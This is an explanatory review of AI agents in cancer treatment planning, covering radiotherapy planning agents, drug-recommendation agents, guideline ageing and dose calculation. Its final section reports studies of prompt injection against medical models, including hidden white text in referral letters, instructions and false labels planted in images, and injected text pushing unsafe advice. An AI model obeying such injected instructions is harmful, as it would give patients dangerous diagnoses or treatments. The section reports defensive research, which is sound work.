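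3. Eclipse optimised the plan again and returned the new dose-volume curves and penalties. A separate arithmetic tool worked out how far each organ was from its goal, since language models are unreliable at sums.
4. The pharynx dose had fallen easily, so the agent tightened that limit further. It made large changes early on and smaller ones later.
5. The jawbone was harder. The agent lowered its limit as far as 58 Gy, but the actual dose stuck at around 70 Gy and the penalty rose sharply. The agent noted that pushing further might cost target coverage, and relaxed the limit.

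The whole process took less than five minutes. Step 5 is the most impressive, because the agent detected from its record of attempts that a goal had reached its physical limit. A simple script that kept tightening the goal would have damaged the rest of the plan.

The 58 Gy may look strange when the doctor asked for 70. But Eclipse squares each miss, so small misses cost almost nothing, and planners have to enter stricter limits than they really want. GPT-4.1 didn't know this unless the researchers told it. They ran the agent with and without a set of planning tips that explained the software's settings, their usual ranges and their effects:

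| Average over 20 patients | Human plan | Agent with tips | Agent without tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord with margin, maximum | 44.9 Gy | 44.5 Gy | 48.9 Gy |
| Brainstem, maximum | 22.1 Gy | 24.6 Gy | 27.6 Gy |
| Left parotid, median | 22.7 Gy | 19.2 Gy | 23.2 Gy |
| Right parotid, median | 22.5 Gy | 20.5 Gy | 24.9 Gy |
| Pharynx, median | 47.5 Gy | 39.9 Gy | 49.2 Gy |
| Hottest point in the plan | 76.2 Gy | 74.5 Gy | 74.2 Gy |

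With the tips, the agent matched or beat the human plans on most measures, though not for the brainstem. Without them, its plans were clearly worse, and the average cord dose rose above the 45 Gy that the doctor allowed in the example case. The tips change slowly enough that a hospital can write them down once and store them locally, so the agent had no need to look anything up on the web.

The parotid result probably makes the agent look better than it is. When a parotid overlaps the target, Duke's doctors sometimes set no numerical goal for it, and the human planners then concentrate on other organs. The agent tried to spare the gland anyway, which may be an improvement or just a different priority. The study also covered only 20 past patients at one hospital and compared doses, without asking doctors which plan they would use.

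### SAGE and brain metastases

In *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning*, Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues (2025) tested SAGE, the agent from Henry Ford Health, on 41 past patients with a single brain metastasis, a tumour that has spread from elsewhere in the body. Each had received 18 Gy in one fraction, or session. Precision matters more here than in a long course because a mistake can't be corrected in a later session.

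The researchers compared Llama 3.1-70B, which answers directly, with QwQ-32B, which writes out its reasoning first. Both are open models and ran on the hospital's own computers. The agent had up to ten rounds to meet all the goals. A medical physicist then reviewed the plan and could send it back once, with a standard request to fit the high dose more tightly around the tumour.

With the reasoning model, a median of 96.8% of the target received the prescribed dose, compared with 96.5% in the human plans and 96.2% with the other model. No AI plan fell below the required 95%. The maximum dose and the fit around the tumour didn't differ significantly from those in the human plans. The reasoning model also gave a significantly lower dose to the right cochlea, part of the inner ear, but not to the left, so this difference may not mean much.

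In a study of 41 patients, "no significant difference" means that any difference was too small or too variable to detect. It doesn't show that the plans are equally good. SAGE also had a considerable advantage because it used the beam directions that a human had already chosen for each patient. In *d* = *Ax*, this fixed *A*, so SAGE only had to steer the search for *x*. Good final doses also don't prove that every command reached Eclipse, as the failed run in SAGE's logs demonstrated.

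### ARCHERY and what "acceptable" means

The largest test of AI planning so far is ARCHERY, a trial of the Radiation Planning Assistant from MD Anderson. The trial ran in six public hospitals in India, Jordan, Malaysia and South Africa and covered cervical, prostate, and head and neck cancer. *ARCHERY* (Aggarwal, Court and colleagues, 2023) gives a planned sample of 990 patients, 330 for each cancer, and the hospitals eventually recruited more than 1,000.

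Each patient had two plans made from the same CT scan. Local staff made one by hand in the usual way and treated the patient with it. The software made the other, which was not used for treatment. For cervical and head and neck cancers, a doctor first outlined the visible tumour by hand. The software then outlined the organs at risk and the areas where the cancer might have spread, and calculated the plan. So ARCHERY didn't test whether AI can find the tumour in those two cancers.

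Two experienced oncologists independently scored the software's outlines from 1 to 4, with a third to settle disagreements. A score of 4 meant the outlines needed no changes, and 3 meant they needed minor changes that were unlikely to affect the result of treatment. A score of 1 or 2 meant they needed major changes, without which the patient might have a lower chance of cure or more side effects. The dose got a similar score, mostly from an automatic check against fixed goals. A plan was acceptable only if both the outlines and the dose scored 3 or 4.

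The lead researcher, Ajay Aggarwal, presented the first results in Stockholm on 18 May 2026, according to ESTRO's *Highlights* (2026), the programme of the European radiotherapy congress. The software produced high-quality plans for more than 95% of cervical cancer cases and 85% of prostate cases. ecancer's *AI tool for radiotherapy can support the global effort to eliminate cervical cancer* (2026), a University College London announcement, says planning can take just over an hour instead of many hours over several weeks.

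The strong cervical result matters because only about 10% of people in low-income countries who need radiotherapy get it. For prostate cancer, the announcement describes 85% of plans as suitable for routine use. But the trial was designed to show that the true rate was above 90%, on the assumption that it would be 95%, and according to the protocol, doctors would be unlikely to accept 80%. With 330 patients, the margin of error on 85% is about four percentage points, so the prostate plans appear to have missed the trial's own standard. Using them could still save time if staff check every plan and redo the roughly one in seven that fails, but they would be a poor choice for a clinic that hoped to skip the check.

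King's College London's *AI tool for radiotherapy shows promise in global effort to eliminate cervical cancer* (2026) describes the figures as pre-publication results and the head and neck results as due later in 2026. Neither those results nor a full paper seems to have come out by early December. Head and neck is the hardest of the three sites to plan because many sensitive organs lie close to the target, so a patient with throat cancer can't yet learn much from ARCHERY.

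A rating of "acceptable" is a judgement about a plan and doesn't directly measure survival. Nobody in ARCHERY was treated with an AI plan, and the researchers collected no information on cures or side effects. They argue that plans which meet validated standards shouldn't lead to important differences in outcome. That is plausible, as the standards come from long experience with radiotherapy, but only a trial that treats patients with AI plans and follows them for years could confirm it. Reviewers also didn't score the manual plans, so the results can't show whether the software did better or worse than the local staff. The figures apply only to the kinds of patients the trial admitted. ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence tool to automate radiotherapy treatment* (2022), the trial's registry entry, excludes anyone with a metal implant in the treatment area, such as an artificial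 hip, and anyone who has already had their tumour surgically removed.

### A plan from a web service

A clinic uploads a CT scan and request form to the Radiation Planning Assistant, which calculates the plan on remote servers in its own copy of Eclipse. According to MD Anderson's *About the Radiation Planning Assistant*, separate algorithms then flag suspicious outlines and plans for the user.

The clinic downloads the result into its own planning system and must calculate the dose again, because *A* depends on the machine. The same beamlet intensities can give a slightly different dose on a linear accelerator in Bloemfontein than on the one the service assumed. For the same reason, every clinic must pass an independent audit of its beams and planning system before it can register.

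MD Anderson's *Radiation Planning Assistant delivering on the promise of AI* puts the cost at around $10 per patient, with capacity for more than 100,000 plans a year, and says clinics that can't afford commercial software should get the service free. MD Anderson is still working out how to make the programme pay for itself on those terms.

The Radiation Planning Assistant has reached few clinics so far. *The Radiation Planning Assistant* (Court, 2025) reports that the tool was first used for a patient in May 2024, in South Africa. A year later, six South African hospitals had completed registration, and Indonesia, Zambia, Brazil and Mozambique were next. Clinics still need an invitation to use it. The paper also cites a review of simple cervical cancer plans at a hospital in Tanzania, where two oncologists would have used 97% of the plans without changes. They needed about six minutes to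 check each one.

User input may be a weaker part of the service than the AI. *Leveraging large language models for heuristic usability assessment of medical software* (Court, Smit and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the developers' risk assessments, the most likely failure was often a user entering the wrong data. At a meeting in Durban in 2025, users asked for a warning when someone puts a reference point in the wrong place on the scan. The software currently lets the user carry on.

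### A plan from a model inside the hospital

By contrast, DOLA, an earlier agent from Henry Ford Health, connects the open model Llama 3.1 directly to a commercial planning system (Nusrat, Luo and colleagues, *Autonomous Radiotherapy Treatment Planning Using DOLA*, 2025). Everything ran on secure local computers, so patient data never had to leave the hospital. DOLA also uses retrieval, which doesn't have to involve an outside connection. In SAGE, for example, retrieval fetches only the agent's own earlier settings and the doses they produced.

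The Radiation Planning Assistant also does more of the work than DOLA. The web service needs only a CT scan and returns both outlines and a plan, which suits a clinic with few specialists. A local agent like DOLA adjusts the optimiser's settings, so someone else has to supply the outlines and goals, and the hospital has to run its own hardware. SAGE used eight NVIDIA A100 processors, far more than most small clinics have. Smaller models may be enough for easier cases, though. *Local large language model‐guided optimization for prostate radiotherapy planning* found that a larger local model did not significantly improve prostate plans when the list of objectives was fixed in advance.

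## Choosing drugs and doses, and what outside information adds

Choosing a drug relies more on outside knowledge than planning radiotherapy does, so if connecting an AI to outside data helps anywhere in treatment planning, it should help here.

A language model can recommend a drug from memory, but an agent gathers information first. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Precision oncology*, describe a cycle of planning, tool use and feedback much like that of the radiotherapy agents. For a drug recommendation, the work usually goes like this:

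1. The agent reads the history, scan reports and genetic results, and works out what is missing.
2. It calls tools to fill the gaps, for example to measure a tumour on two scans or look up a mutation.
3. It searches guidelines and trial reports for passages that fit this patient.
4. It writes a recommendation and cites a source for each claim, so that a doctor can check it.

### An agent for 20 simulated patients

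Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, built an agent of this kind around OpenAI's GPT-4. They tested it on 20 simulated patients, most of them with cancers of the digestive system. The histories were fictional, but the scans and tissue slides came from real people. The agent had a long list of tools:

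| Tool | What it adds | Does a hospital need the internet for it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Vision | A written report on a CT or MRI image | No, if the hospital runs its own image model |
| MedSAM | The area of a tumour on an image | No |
| Three slide-reading models | Signs of mutations in the genes KRAS and BRAF, and of a DNA repair fault that affects the choice of drug | No |
| Calculator | Arithmetic | No |
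| Library of about 6,800 documents | Guidelines, medical references and clinical scores | No, but someone has to update the library |
| OncoKB, a database of cancer mutations | Drugs that may work against a given mutation, and the strength of the evidence | The study used it live, but a dated copy would contain most of the same facts |
| PubMed and Google | Recent papers and web pages | Yes |

The agent chose which tools to use and in what order. For one patient, it sent two scan images to MedSAM, then used the calculator on the two areas MedSAM returned and found that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14. For another, it ran a slide-reading model, which confirmed a suspected BRAF mutation, and then looked up treatment options for that mutation in OncoKB.

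The agent then had to search the documents. The model split the doctor's question into up to 12 narrower ones, and the software fetched the 40 passages that seemed closest in meaning to each. This kind of matching can treat a question about which drug is approved for lung cancer as very similar to a sentence saying that a drug is *not* approved for it, so a second model re-sorted the passages and kept the best ten. The agent then drafted an answer with citations and compared its sentences with the passages once before finishing.

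Four doctors with experience in oncology graded the results. The researchers had listed 109 statements that a good set of answers should contain, and made them as specific as possible. For example, an answer had to name the exact drug combination, not just "chemotherapy". GPT-4 alone covered 30.3% of the statements, and the agent covered 87.2%. The agent made 56 of the 64 tool calls that the cases required.

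The doctors also divided the agent's answers into 245 parts. They judged 223 correct, 16 wrong but not dangerous, and 6 potentially harmful, a category that includes recommending a drug the patient shouldn't have. The harmful parts were 2.4% of the total, but each patient's answer had about 12 parts, so they could have affected as many as 6 of the 20 patients. Of the agent's 257 citations, 194 supported the claim, 59 were irrelevant and 4 contradicted it, so a doctor who trusted a citation without opening it would have been wrong about a quarter of the time.

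### Why the gain doesn't measure the value of the internet

Much of the agent's advantage over GPT-4 alone (87.2% against 30.3%) probably came from access to the patient's own data, which a hospital already has. The comparison therefore can't support a strong argument for connecting such a system to the web. GPT-4 alone had no access to the scans or slides, so it couldn't determine whether a tumour was growing, which often decides whether the patient should change drugs. In some cases it replied that it couldn't answer, and in others it wrongly guessed that the disease had progressed or disappeared.

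Ferber and colleagues added the image models, the calculator, the stored library and the live search all at once. To measure what the web contributed, they would have had to switch off only the live search. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, see the same problem across their field. Studies compare agents with systems that use different underlying models, training data and amounts of computing, so nobody can tell how much of a gain comes from the agent design.

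Gains tend to be smaller when the baseline is fairer. *MTBBench* (Vasilev et al., 2025) tested models on simulated tumour-board tasks. Specialised tools raised scores by up to 9.0% on tasks that combined different kinds of data and up to 11.2% on tasks that followed a patient over time. These tools were also models for interpreting patient data, so these gains can't be attributed to web access either.

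Ferber's agent also had a privacy problem because it used GPT-4, which runs on OpenAI's servers. The researchers considered GPT-4 unsuitable for real patients under current data protection rules. They tried two open models instead, but Llama-3 70B completed only 39.1% of the required tool calls and Mixtral 8x7B only 7.8%. All three models are now outdated, and the planning agents at Henry Ford Health have since shown that open models running on a hospital's own computers can use tools.

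### Newer models, with and without documents

Models released since GPT-4 remember much more medicine, so they might gain less from looking things up. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, tested this with 50 questions about oral cancer. Each of five models answered once from memory and once with the five most relevant passages from the German national guideline, a stored PDF of 156 pages. A separate AI model then compared the answers with the correct ones:

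| Model | False content, from memory | False content, with the guideline | Change in accuracy (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% of answers | 4% | +0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% | +0.72 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | +0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% | +0.30, not significant |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | +0.36, not significant |

The guideline removed most of the false statements from every model's answers, including GPT-5's. Overall accuracy improved clearly only in the three weaker models. The average answer also shrank from 484 words to 264, which suggests that the models had been padding their answers where they lacked information.

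The test favored retrieval, since the correct answers came from the same guideline that the models could consult, and only 5 of the 50 questions described a patient. Three specialists also graded the answers, supposedly blind, but they could tell which ones had used the guideline 98.5% of the time, so the researchers gave their grades little weight. Even so, retrieval from one stored document, without web access, cut the share of answers with false content from 42% to 4%, averaged over the five models, a drop too large for these flaws to explain.

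A hospital can run such a system on modest hardware. Dhiman, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System*, ran Google's open medical model MedGemma on a single small computer in Hull, England, with 177 pages of British breast cancer guidelines. The system suggested treatments based on recordings of simulated tumour-board meetings. It found 31.8% of the measures the board recommended, compared with 13.6% for a proprietary model. However, the comparison covered only six cases, overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, and both systems missed most of what the board recommended.

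The best evidence on live search comes from De Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026). In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, they used the records of 72 patients at a private clinic in Curitiba, Brazil, to compare models working from memory with the same models using web search, PubMed or a team of cooperating agents. Each answer earned points for good recommendations and lost points for bad ones.

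Search helped in some combinations and made little difference in others, but Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse when it could search the web or PubMed. A model has to choose when to search, what to search for and which results to use, and a weak model can easily pick up irrelevant information. It can also pick up false information that someone planted. The top score, 0.594 out of 1, came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 leading a team that included a fact-checker and whose agents could all search. The scoring has a weakness because Gemini 3.5 Flash, which wrote the criteria from the doctors' real decisions, was also one of the models tested.

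An oncologist then checked ten answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had also worked with a team of agents, and found 75 errors. Only four were outdated claims. The others included 15 wrong recommendations, 12 missing ones, 17 wrong reasons for a correct recommendation, and 14 inaccurate or invented citations. The agents' web access may have kept the number of outdated claims low, but it didn't solve the bigger problem of applying the evidence to the patient. Checking took the oncologist an average of 1 hour and 35 minutes per case, longer than most doctors could spend.

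### When a missing fact leads to the wrong drug

Looking up which mutations cause drug resistance should help a lot. Some mutations make a tumour resistant to a particular drug, and a model without this information may recommend a treatment that can't work. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) tests models on such cases from CIViC, a public database of cancer mutations. GPT-5 endorsed the drug in 21.8% of the cases where the tumour was resistant to it, compared with 68.2% of control cases. It recommended the drug strongly and without reservations in 11.9% of the resistant cases, compared with 8.0% for the older GPT-4.1, even though GPT-5 was better overall at distinguishing resistant cases from controls.

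The researchers also asked GPT-5 directly whether each mutation causes resistance. It gave a usable answer in 302 cases:

- In 74.5% of them, about 225 cases, it knew about the resistance. It endorsed the drug in 8.0% of these, or about 18.
- In about 42 cases it said that it didn't know. It endorsed the drug in 31.0% of these, or about 13.
- In 35 cases it wrongly said that there was no resistance. It endorsed the drug in 85.7% of these, or 30.

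About half of the roughly 61 bad endorsements came from the 35 cases in which GPT-5 got the fact wrong. A database lookup could correct those errors, and a local copy would work as well as a live database for any resistance researchers had already recorded. A lookup probably wouldn't fix the 18 cases in which GPT-5 correctly identified the resistance but still endorsed the drug.

### What agreement with a tumour board shows

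Many studies grade an AI by how often it agrees with a tumour board. The best-known early system graded this way was Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed in the 2010s with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. At a hospital in Bengaluru, India, its advice matched the tumour board's in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. That figure counted a match if Watson listed the board's treatment as either recommended or worth considering, and the board had first reviewed the cases where it disagreed with Watson in light of newer treatments. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations, and that IBM had trained the system on a small number of invented cases. IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022.

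Newer models show moderate to high agreement with tumour boards on a much wider range of cancers. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a 2026 study of 106 patients at a cancer hospital in Hyderabad, India. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4 or GPT-5, fully agreed with the board on the main question in 54.7% of cases, partly agreed in 33% and disagreed in 12.3%. Agreement was highest on whether to aim for a cure or for relief of symptoms (1.74 on a scale from 0 to 2) and lower on the choice of drugs (1.40).

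Partial agreement didn't necessarily mean the AI was wrong. The assessors preferred the AI's version in 19.8% of all cases and the board's in 13.2%. A simple agreement score would have counted both sets of cases against the AI.

In *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making*, Viculin, Vrdoljak and colleagues (2026) evaluated the board's recommendations as well as the AI's. They removed patients' identities from the files of 100 consecutive lung cancer cases at the University Hospital of Split in Croatia and gave the files to GPT-5-Thinking and the open model DeepSeek. The files were messy, as real files are, with missing results and findings out of order. Two lung oncologists from other hospitals graded all the recommendations from 1 to 5, without labels showing their source.

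In the first 50 cases, GPT-5 averaged 4.90 and the board 4.14. In the other 50, when the board knew about the comparison, the scores were 4.79 and 4.34. This looks like a clear win for GPT-5, but there are several reasons to doubt it:

- GPT-5's score is the average of three grades, for further scans, further tissue tests and treatment, whereas the board got a single overall grade. On treatment alone, GPT-5 scored 4.46 in the second group, barely above the board.
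- GPT-5 writes long, complete checklists. These tend to earn good marks, and they may have shown the graders which answer came from an AI.
- The graders often disagreed with each other. They independently gave the board's decision the same grade in only 30.7% of cases, and in another 30.7% they were more than one point apart.

Some of the advice was also dangerous, despite the high average grades. GPT-5 received a grade of 2 or lower for treatment or usefulness in 3 of the 100 cases, and DeepSeek did in 16. One answer recommended the immunotherapy drug nivolumab for a patient with an aortic aneurysm and a blood clot, without discussing the risk to the blood vessels. Others proposed aggressive treatment before anyone had confirmed how far the cancer had spread.

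If a model agrees with a board, its advice is roughly what specialists would say about the same file, which is useful if a hospital wants a second opinion. But the advice may still be wrong, because the board and the model may share a mistake. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, since the board may know something that isn't in the file, such as that the patient lives four hours from the nearest clinic and can't come in every week. None of these studies followed patients to see who lived longer.

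It would help to know how often two tumour boards agree with each other. If two good boards choose the same drug for only 70% of patients, a model that matches one of them 70% of the time is doing as well as we could expect. A trial in Paris called BEACON is collecting this information. Tundra Space's *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Tumour Boards for Oncology Treatment Recommendations*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the design. Two separate boards and six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, will judge the same 100 invented cases, and the researchers will count seriously harmful recommendations separately from agreement. The trial should finish in March 2027, but the models have no web access or retrieval, so it won't show what connecting them to outside data adds.

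Hospitals are more likely to use AI to assist doctors than to replace a tumour board. The trial summary *AI language tools to help tumor care teams write MDT reports* describes a randomised trial, based in Guangzhou, China, that plans to enrol 60 junior cancer doctors. It will test whether a language model helps them write tumour-board reports faster and more accurately. This is closer to how hospitals are likely to use AI, although a doctor who relies too heavily on the model could write a worse report.

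### How fast the knowledge ages

A language model's built-in knowledge stops where its training data ends. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 50 new drugs in 2024, roughly 15 of them for cancer. At that rate, a model whose training data ended two years ago is missing about 30 cancer drug approvals. The data may include trial reports on some of those drugs, but not their approval. The count also leaves out new uses for older drugs, which are more common.

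Guidelines can change faster than that. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a group of American cancer centres, numbers its revisions within each year. *An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer* (2026) uses version 4.2025 of the NCCN colon cancer guideline and version 3.2025 of the rectal cancer guideline. The colon guideline had changed at least three times since the first 2025 version. Many revisions are small and affect few patients, so an old copy becomes dangerous more slowly than the version number might suggest. In July 2026, Vollmer and colleagues were still testing models against the German oral cancer guideline from March 2021.

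The colorectal study also shows why stored copies of guidelines go out of date. Its developers converted the guideline's branching charts into step-by-step rules, cut the text into short passages, and labelled each passage with details such as the cancer's stage and whether it had spread. The labels keep the system from giving a patient with early cancer advice meant for advanced cancer. An AI model wrote the first set of labels, and two oncologists reviewed them. Each new version of the guideline requires repeating at least some of this work. When the paper came out in August 2026, the system's library still held the 2025 guidelines, which is understandable for research but would be poor practice in a clinic.

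Even the newest guideline can lag behind trial results. Ferber and colleagues point to lung cancer, where drugs aimed at particular mutations change quickly, and suggest that an agent could compare the guideline with a live search. That seems reasonable for a patient who has run out of standard options, as long as the answer makes clear which parts come from the guideline and which from a recent paper. For a common cancer with a well-established first treatment, a new paper is much less likely to change the decision.

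Some developers want agents to look well beyond standard treatment. Tae Hyun Hwang of Vanderbilt University is building a group of agents that combines guidelines with off-label evidence and experimental drugs in active trials, according to *Eye on AI* from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). Such a system needs live information about which trials are open. As of June 2026, Hwang couldn't say when doctors might start using it.

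### Calculating a dose

For calculating doses, a reliable calculator helps a model much more than web access does. Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, summarises an experiment in which Goodell and colleagues tested language models on a range of clinical calculations. With calculators built for each task, wrong answers fell from 88% to 16% for agents based on Llama and from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT. These calculators also worked better than having the model look up documents or write its own code. But 4.8% is still about one wrong answer in 21, which is far too many for chemotherapy without a further check.

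An AI model can get a dose wrong even when its calculator works perfectly. *MedCalc-Bench*, a 2024 test of medical calculation, separates three abilities: knowing the right formula, finding the right values in the patient's notes, and doing the arithmetic. A calculator supplies the formula and does the arithmetic, but the model still has to choose the right calculator and fill in the values. *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (Wan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that the best of nine models, OpenAI's o1, correctly answered 66.0% of 100 questions about choosing a calculator, while two people with medical training averaged 79.5%. About half of the best models' mistakes came from misunderstanding the case, and only 7.1% from not knowing the calculators. o1 is now old, and newer models probably do better.

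The calculator also has to be correct. *AgentMD* describes an AI system that built more than 2,000 medical calculators from the abstracts of published papers. According to Ahn, the logic was correct in 87.6% of those checked. That is impressive for automatic work, but about one in eight had a fault, and a hospital that connected them to its prescribing software would repeat each fault for every patient. For dosing, a hospital is better off with a short list of calculators that its pharmacists have tested.

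Carboplatin, whose dose depends on kidney function, shows how these errors look in practice. Doctors calculate the dose with Calvert's formula, which dates from 1989:

dose in mg = AUC × (GFR + 25)

AUC is the doctor's target for total exposure to the drug, meaning its concentration in the blood added up over time. GFR is the rate at which the kidneys filter the blood, in millilitres per minute. The kidneys remove most of the carboplatin, and the 25 accounts for what the body removes in other ways. A patient whose body removes the drug faster needs a higher dose to reach the same exposure.

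Suppose the patient is a 60-year-old man who weighs 81 kg, and the doctor wants an AUC of 5. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly, and a standard formula for estimating a man's GFR from it is

GFR = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine).

Before the first course, his creatinine is 1.0 milligrams per decilitre. His GFR is 80 × 81 ÷ 72 = 90, and the dose is 5 × (90 + 25) = 575 mg. By the third course, his creatinine has risen to 2.0. His GFR has halved to 45, and the dose should be 5 × (45 + 25) = 350 mg.

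| What the software does at the third course | Dose | Compared with the correct dose |
|---|---|---|
| Uses today's blood test | 350 mg | Correct |
| Uses the blood test from before the first course | 575 mg | 64% too high |
| Uses today's blood test but leaves out the 25 | 225 mg | 36% too low |

A dose based on the old blood test would expose the patient to an AUC of about 8.2 (575 ÷ 70) when the doctor wanted 5. Too much carboplatin suppresses the bone marrow, so he could develop a serious infection or bleeding. A pharmacist who checked only the arithmetic would find no error.

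A web search wouldn't catch this error, because the correct creatinine value is in the hospital's own laboratory system. Outside knowledge occasionally matters. In 2010 the FDA advised doctors to cap the estimated GFR at 125 mL/min when calculating carboplatin doses, because a change in how laboratories measured creatinine could make kidneys look healthier than they were. With a target AUC of 5, the cap limits the dose to 750 mg. A hospital can add a rule like that to its dose calculator once.

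The calculator also needs to check its inputs. Many countries report creatinine in micromoles per litre, and on that scale this patient's first result would be 88. If the software read it as 88 milligrams per decilitre, it would estimate a GFR of about 1 and suggest roughly 130 mg, less than a quarter of the right dose. No living patient has a creatinine level that high, so a well-designed calculator would reject the number. An old result is harder to detect, because 1.0 is a normal value. The software also has to check the date and prompt for a new blood test if the last one is from before the previous course.

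## How false or hostile content can change a recommendation

Any planning AI can make a wrong recommendation if the material it reads contains something false, whether by accident or because someone put it there. The old blood test in the carboplatin example shows how this can happen. Systems built on language models also sometimes follow instructions in a text that they should use only as information.

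### Why a model can mistake content for instructions

When a doctor asks a language model a question, the software joins the developer's instructions, the question, the patient's file and any retrieved documents into one long text. The model then works out, piece by piece, what should come next. Well-designed ordinary software keeps commands and data apart, so a treatment planning system won't carry out an order that someone typed into the surname field. A language model has no such barrier, so developers mark where each part begins and train the model to put their instructions first. This is only learned behaviour, and it sometimes fails. Models that read images have the same problem, because they convert pictures into the same internal form as words.

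Suppose the throat cancer patient's referral letter is a file containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to summarise the scan as normal. The doctor sees a blank line, but the software extracts all the text, and the model may follow the instruction. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, call this indirect prompt injection because the instruction comes from outside material, not from the user.

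There are other ways to corrupt a recommendation, and they work differently:

| Route | What someone changes | When it takes effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Adds text that the model treats as an instruction | When the model reads it | A hidden sentence in a referral letter |
| Poisoned training data | Plants false material where a developer will collect it | Before the hospital gets the model | Fake articles that praise a useless drug |
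| Poisoned retrieval source | Falsifies a guideline, database entry or web page | When the model looks it up | A spinal cord limit of 54 Gy instead of 45 |
| Altered patient data | Changes a value or a scan in the record | When any software or doctor uses it | A creatinine of 2.0 becomes 1.0 |

Training a model to ignore hidden instructions does not protect against the false creatinine value. The model would still recommend an overdose, even while behaving exactly as its developers intended.

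### Hidden text and altered scans

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, showed four models images of confirmed cancers from 18 patients, including CT scans, ultrasound images and photographs of melanomas. They then repeated the test with an added instruction to overlook the tumour. The instruction was in the typed question, in the image itself or in the image before it, and some versions used tiny or nearly invisible letters. Across 594 attacks, every model missed far more tumours:

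| Model | Missed the tumour, normal request | Missed the tumour, with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The attacker only had to change the image or the question before it reached the model, and needed no access to the model itself. Hospitals often receive scans from outside radiologists on unprotected CDs, which could give an attacker the opportunity. The researchers also had a second copy of each model check the first one's answer for malicious content, but this failed for all of them except possibly Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

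All four models are now old, and 18 patients is a small sample. But models from 2026 did even worse in a similar test. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, gave Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 close-up images of 52 skin lesions, half of them melanomas. They added a one-word wrong diagnosis either in a corner of the image or in its metadata, the descriptive information stored in the file. Accuracy fell from around 60% to between 0 and 1.9%. When the researchers asked each question three times, the models gave the same wrong answer almost every time, so repeating the question would only have made a doctor more confident in that answer.

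This was a worst case, because the attacker has to know the true diagnosis to plant the opposite one. Without the label, the models' accuracy was also close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it isn't surprising that they relied on it. A one-word label works more like false evidence than an instruction, which makes it hard to classify the attack as either prompt injection or altered data.

Misleading content can cause several of an agent's tools to make the same error, leaving no conflict between them for the agent to notice. *Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that judges skin lesions in two ways. One part finds similar photographs in a library of past cases, and the other is a language model that looks at the picture and the search results. With misleading text on the lesion, both parts gave the same wrong answer in 55% of cases. This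 fell to 35% when the search tool used the whole photograph instead of a close-up, because shrinking the photograph made the letters too small for the tool to read. The order of two routine image-processing steps therefore affected how often the two parts contradicted each other. The language models tested were small, with about 7 billion parameters each.

False text can also mislead models that interpret video. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) added false text to 100 video clips of operations. When the text was visible throughout, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant of the four models, fell from 80% to 50%.

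An attacker can also alter the anatomy shown in a scan. In 2019 Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel built software that adds lung tumours to CT scans or removes them. Three radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with a fake tumour and found nothing wrong in 94% of those with a real tumour removed. After the researchers warned them about the tampering, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added tumours and 87% of those with tumours removed. With a hospital's permission, the team also planted a small device in its radiology network and was able to intercept scans because they were sent unencrypted. A planning AI that received an altered scan would have no basis for treating it differently from a genuine one.

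### Altered messages, records and documents

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They wrote 12 scenarios and ran each one three times per model. Partway through, a program secretly added text to the patient's message. Some additions used the patient's situation to make a bad treatment sound sensible, such as red ginseng for someone with cancer. Others cited invented studies and guidelines to justify much more dangerous advice, such as taking thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, during pregnancy.

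The model gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations, compared with 4 of 108 without the added text. In 75 of them, the bad advice was still there two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety. In October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts. This test covered only one scenario, and those models are now a year old.

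The attacker in this follow-up needed malicious code in the patient's web browser that could rewrite messages on their way to the model. Code with that much access could probably also rewrite the answer on the screen, without having to fool the model.

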